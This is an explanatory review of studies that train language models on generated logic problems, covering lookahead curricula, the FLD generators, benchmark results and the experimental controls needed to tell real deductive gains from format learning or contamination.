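In 2020, training on ParaRules raised a model's score on it from 66.6% to 98.8%, but people first had to write thousands of sentences. Generated problems cost almost nothing to produce, so they would be far more useful for training if they also improved a model's performance on text with other wording. Huang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by training Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on templated rules and measuring its accuracy on 14 reasoning benchmarks, including ParaRules.

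### Naming the next step of a proof

Every training problem supplies a starting fact, some rules and a provable goal, all with made-up adjectives. The model has to name the next adjective in the proof. In one published problem, Krystal is "ugphi" and the goal is to prove that Krystal is "asico". There are four rules, written here as formulas:

- ugphi → itaema
- itaema → isum
- ugphi → nwazao
- nwazao → asico

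Two rules apply to Krystal at the start. One leads through "itaema" to a dead end, so the right answer is "nwazao". This problem has a lookahead of 2, because finding the right branch takes two rounds of search from the starting fact. Lookahead can be much smaller than proof depth. If only one rule applies at the start, the lookahead is 1 no matter how far away the goal is.

"Implicit" means that the model does this search without writing any intermediate steps. Huang and colleagues argue that the skill also matters for models that write out their reasoning, because a model that can search further ahead chooses fewer steps that don't lead to the answer. Most of InstructGPT's failures on PrOntoQA came from choosing such steps.

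The logic is simpler than RuleTaker's. No rule has two conditions or contains "not", and every goal is provable, so the model gets no training in identifying false or unknown statements.

### Raising the difficulty in stages

The curriculum starts with small lookaheads and raises the maximum in equal steps. With a step size of 8, the first stage has lookaheads from 1 to 8, the second from 1 to 16, and so on. The model moves to the next stage once it gets 98% of the last 800 problems right. The pool of made-up adjectives grows at the same time, so that early problems reuse a small set of words.

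With this curriculum, the smaller Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads up to 256, compared with only about 45% when it trained on the full range from the start with the same amount of computation. In the published examples, two rules apply to the starting fact, so picking one at random would do about as well as the model trained without the curriculum. For maximum lookaheads between 96 and 128, both methods worked, but training without the curriculum took 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation.

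Pretraining on ordinary text cut the computation Qwen3-0.6B needed to reach a lookahead of 35 by a factor of about 117, compared with starting from random parameters, even though the adjectives are nonsense.

### Where the limit lies

The "limit" in the paper's title is a ceiling on lookahead. Each new stage tends to cost more than the last, and Huang and colleagues describe the slowdown with the formula

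*L* = *L*max × [1 − exp(−(*C* / *C*₀)^*k*)]

where *L* is the lookahead reached, *C* is the computation spent, and *L*max, *C*₀ and *k* are fitted to each model. The fitted ceiling *L*max is 51 for Pythia-410M, 82 for Pythia-1.4B, 235 for Pythia-2.8B and 324 for Qwen3-0.6B.

The evidence for a ceiling is good for Pythia-1.4B, which reached 75 and used about 42% of its computation on the last five stages. The evidence is weaker for Pythia-2.8B, which had reached only 133 and could plausibly have a ceiling anywhere from 175 to 315.

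The researchers call the ceiling the model's "maximum intrinsic lookahead", but it may depend as much on the training schedule as on the model. All these fits come from a curriculum that raised the lookahead by one at a time. Qwen3-0.6B reached a lookahead of 244 that way, but it reached 256 with less than a fifth of the computation when the curriculum used steps of eight.

### Scores before and after training

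For the benchmark tests, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B up to a lookahead of 48. They took 6% of the training examples from a general instruction dataset to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. In every test below, the model had to choose an answer label without writing any reasoning, so the scores understate what it could do with a chain of thought.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The models in the last two columns used the same amount of computation. One trained on the same kind of problems without the curriculum, and the other trained only on the instruction data.

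| Test | Guessing | Before training | After the curriculum | Without the curriculum | Instruction data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, open-world | 33.3 | 40.3 | 54.9 | 40.6 | 47.8 |
| ProofWriter, closed-world | 50 | 52.7 | 67.9 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
| RuleTaker | about 50 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 70.4 |
| PrOntoQA, depths 1 to 64 | 50 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 52.0 | 52.2 |
| ParaRules | 33.3 | 43.8 | 55.1 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

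The paper mainly compares models trained with and without the curriculum. On the 4,566 label-balanced ParaRules questions, the curriculum model scores 4.7 points higher. This is evidence that the order of the training problems matters, but it doesn't show that deduction practice helps with paraphrased text.

The untrained model and the instruction-only model, both in the paper's appendix, are better comparisons for that. The model trained with generated proofs scored 11.3 points higher on ParaRules than the untrained model, but the instruction-only model, trained without them, gained 13.3 points. The two-point difference is about the size of the sampling error, which suggests that deduction practice did no better than ordinary instruction data.

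The curriculum model did better on templated text, where it beat the instruction-only model by 7.1 points on open-world ProofWriter, 9.9 on closed-world ProofWriter and 4.9 on PrOntoQA. This advantage disappeared on ParaRules, whose questions come from the same open-world ProofWriter collection but are worded more freely. The advantage was also absent on the human-written prose of FOLIO, where accuracy went from 45.3% to 45.8%, and the model-written prose of ProverQA, where it went from 48.0% to 47.8%.

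Better deduction may not explain all of the gains, even on templated text. After training, accuracy fell by 7.8 points on RuleTaker but rose by 15.2 on closed-world ProofWriter, a repaired version of RuleTaker. The RuleTaker prompts contained five solved examples, while the ProofWriter prompts contained none. Before training, the model scored much higher on RuleTaker than on ProofWriter, but afterward it scored higher on ProofWriter. Training may therefore have changed how the model responds to a prompt as well as how it reasons.

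The scores also moved erratically during training:

| Maximum lookahead | ProofWriter, open-world (%) | ParaRules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| 8 | 41.1 | 46.1 |
| 16 | 33.6 | 36.2 |
| 32 | 39.3 | 39.1 |
| 48 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

At a lookahead of 16, accuracy dropped almost to the level of guessing. It should have risen more steadily if a longer lookahead were improving the model's deduction. A model that gave nearly every question the same label would score about 33%, so changes in how strongly the model favored one label could explain why scores on both tests fell and rose together. Every figure comes from a single training run, and another run might have ended with a lower score.

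PrOntoQA is the cleanest of these tests. The original problems stop at about five steps, so Huang and colleagues rewrote the generator to produce 500 problems at each of eight depths from 1 to 64. The improvement is real but small, and an accuracy of 57.1% is still close to guessing.

### FLD: building the proof first

An earlier project at Hitachi had more success with reworded text. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, introduced a generator called FLD (Formal Logic Deduction). RuleTaker's generator makes a random theory and then checks what follows. FLD starts with the proof:

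1. It picks a deduction rule at random and attaches others to its conclusion or premises until the proof is large enough.
2. It adds irrelevant facts that resemble the needed ones, such as (A ∧ C) → B alongside (A ∧ B) → C.
3. It puts each formula into English with a randomly chosen template, such as "If A, then B" or "A leads to B", and fills in random words. The result can be about a hamburger that runs.
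4. For questions with the answer "unknown", it removes some of the facts that the proof needs.

The deduction rules are the axioms of first-order logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that every other valid rule follows from this small set. For example, "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" together imply "A leads to C". To derive this from the axioms, one supposes A, derives B and then C, and concludes that A leads to C.

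The researchers trained T5 on 30,000 problems from one collection, then on 300 from a second, and tested it on the second. The table shows the percentage of questions for which T5 got both the answer and the proof right. The version of FLD used here has proofs of up to three steps.

| First trained on | Tested on ParaRules | Tested on FLD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.3 | 54.7 |
| RuleTaker | 91.3 | 54.5 |
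| ParaRules | 93.9 | 54.5 |
| FLD | 72.9 | 79.1 |

Training on RuleTaker raised T5's score on ParaRules by 27 points. The 300 reworded examples can't explain this gain, because the model in the first row was also trained on them. The result strongly supports the view that most of the zero-shot failures on ParaRules came from misinterpreting the reworded text, not from deduction that works only with the template wording. T5 could apply what it had learned from templates after training on a few hundred reworded problems.

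Training the model on RuleTaker did not improve its score on FLD, whose proofs need different deduction rules. This model had more trouble with unfamiliar logic than with unfamiliar wording. Training on FLD did raise its ParaRules score, but only by about nine points.

The gains were much smaller on EntailmentBank, a collection of human-written proofs whose steps are often looser than strict logic. Training on FLD raised proof accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points on EntailmentBank's three tasks, and training on RuleTaker helped about as much.

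### Which design choices mattered

In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) trained the Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on synthetic rules. Their new collection, FLD×2, has about 50 deduction rules, a vocabulary of about 100,000 words and more templates. Its irrelevant statements closely resemble relevant ones, such as a rule with one condition too many. The models learned to write out the proof as well as the answer.

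After training on 100,000 problems, the 70B model's average on nine logic benchmarks rose from 57.4% to 66.1%. The same number of RuleTaker problems raised it to 61.4%, and PARARULE-Plus only to 57.7%. The researchers left the training collections out of the tests because models often overfit to superficial cues in them. But two of the nine benchmarks, RobustLR and AbductionRules, are also templated, so the average does not measure performance on natural prose alone.

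They then removed one feature of FLD×2 at a time and retrained the 8B model:

| Training data | Logic average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Full FLD×2 | 52.2 |
| Only 100 words | 52.2 |
| Only one wording per formula | 52.2 |
| Only one-step proofs | 51.5 |
| Only two deduction rules | 50.4 |
| No irrelevant facts | 49.9 |

Morishita and colleagues conclude that every feature is indispensable, but varied wording and a large vocabulary made no difference to the logic average. The average over all 31 benchmarks fell slightly without them, but all five reduced versions lost about two points on the same group of commonsense and science tests, whichever feature was missing. This suggests that the loss came from a difference in how the researchers ran these experiments, not from removing the features.

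The 2023 experiments support the same conclusion. Adding irrelevant facts to the training data raised accuracy from 56.7% to 66.8% on problems that contained them, whereas varying the wording raised the average over four tests only from 70.4% to 70.7%. Varied wording seems to have raised accuracy on ParaRules from 71.3% to 73.4%, although the table labels this row as the bird and circuit problems. The row's other figures match the ParaRules results elsewhere in the paper. Morishita and colleagues suggest that pretraining has already taught models many ways to say "if A, then B" but has given them less practice at ignoring irrelevant facts.

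In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that richer logic mattered even more. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for picking the one statement out of four that followed from generated facts and rules. At comparable proof depths, training on single-condition rules raised its average on mathematics and science benchmarks by 0.5 points, and adding "and", "or", "not" and rules about everybody raised the gain to 8.1 points. Huang and colleagues used only single-condition rules, which may be one reason so little carried over. Even with richer logic, Wang and colleagues' most deeply trained models did no better than guessing on proofs about three times as deep as those they were trained on.

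Training on generated problems can also make a model perform worse. When Morishita and colleagues trained the 8B model on PARARULE-Plus without a method that keeps parameters close to their original values, its average score across all benchmarks fell from 47.9% to 43.5%. They suspect that invented facts in the training data displaced real facts the model had already learned.

### What else could raise the score

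*LogiNumSynth* (2025) reports that Qwen3-1.7B scored 10.2 points higher on FOLIO after training on generated problems that combine logic and arithmetic. Comparing scores from before and after training can't by itself show that the model became better at deduction, because training can also raise scores in other ways.

One such effect is learning the answer format. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* by rewarding models only for putting their answers between the required markers. This reward raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, from 0.02 to 0.43 out of 1. A researcher who trained that model on logic and compared only its scores before and after could mistake better formatting for better reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B already used the format, and its score rose only from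 0.36 to 0.38. Rewarding it for correct answers to generated arithmetic problems raised its score to 0.48, so that gain needs another explanation.

The table shows which controls each study ran.

| Study | Untrained model | Equal training without valid logic | Answer-format practice | Test items seen in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Instruction data only | Partly, through the instruction data | New PrOntoQA problems, but ParaRules is public |
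| Morishita and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No | Same 300 examples for every model | ParaRules is newer than T5's pretraining text |
| Morishita and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | No, but equal training on four logic collections | Solved examples in the prompts | No check on the public tests |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Reward unrelated to correctness | Partly, through the same control | Public mathematics and science tests |
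| Kabra and colleagues | Yes | Partly, through the format reward | Yes | New problems about fictional worlds |

The control without valid logic matters because training on wrong reasoning can also improve performance. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models improved on reasoning tasks after training on a stronger model's worked solutions, even when every solution ended in a wrong answer. A gain therefore doesn't prove that the model learned from correct deductions. The result doesn't show that logic is irrelevant, however, because these solutions may still contain many sound steps.

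Wang and colleagues found that rewards unrelated to correctness did not reproduce their gains. Huang and colleagues' instruction-only model is a useful control for the amount of training, but its training text differs from the generated problems in almost every respect. A stricter control would keep the generated rules and questions but pair each problem with the answer to a different one. If ParaRules accuracy still rose, something other than the logic would have to be the cause.

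It is harder to rule out that Qwen3-1.7B saw ParaRules problems during pretraining, because the dataset has been public since 2020. This exposure could have raised the model's score before the additional training, but the trained models started from the same parameters, so exposure alone can't explain why they improved. The additional training could still have made remembered answers easier to retrieve. Testing on newly paraphrased problems would rule this out, as the new PrOntoQA problems do for templated text.
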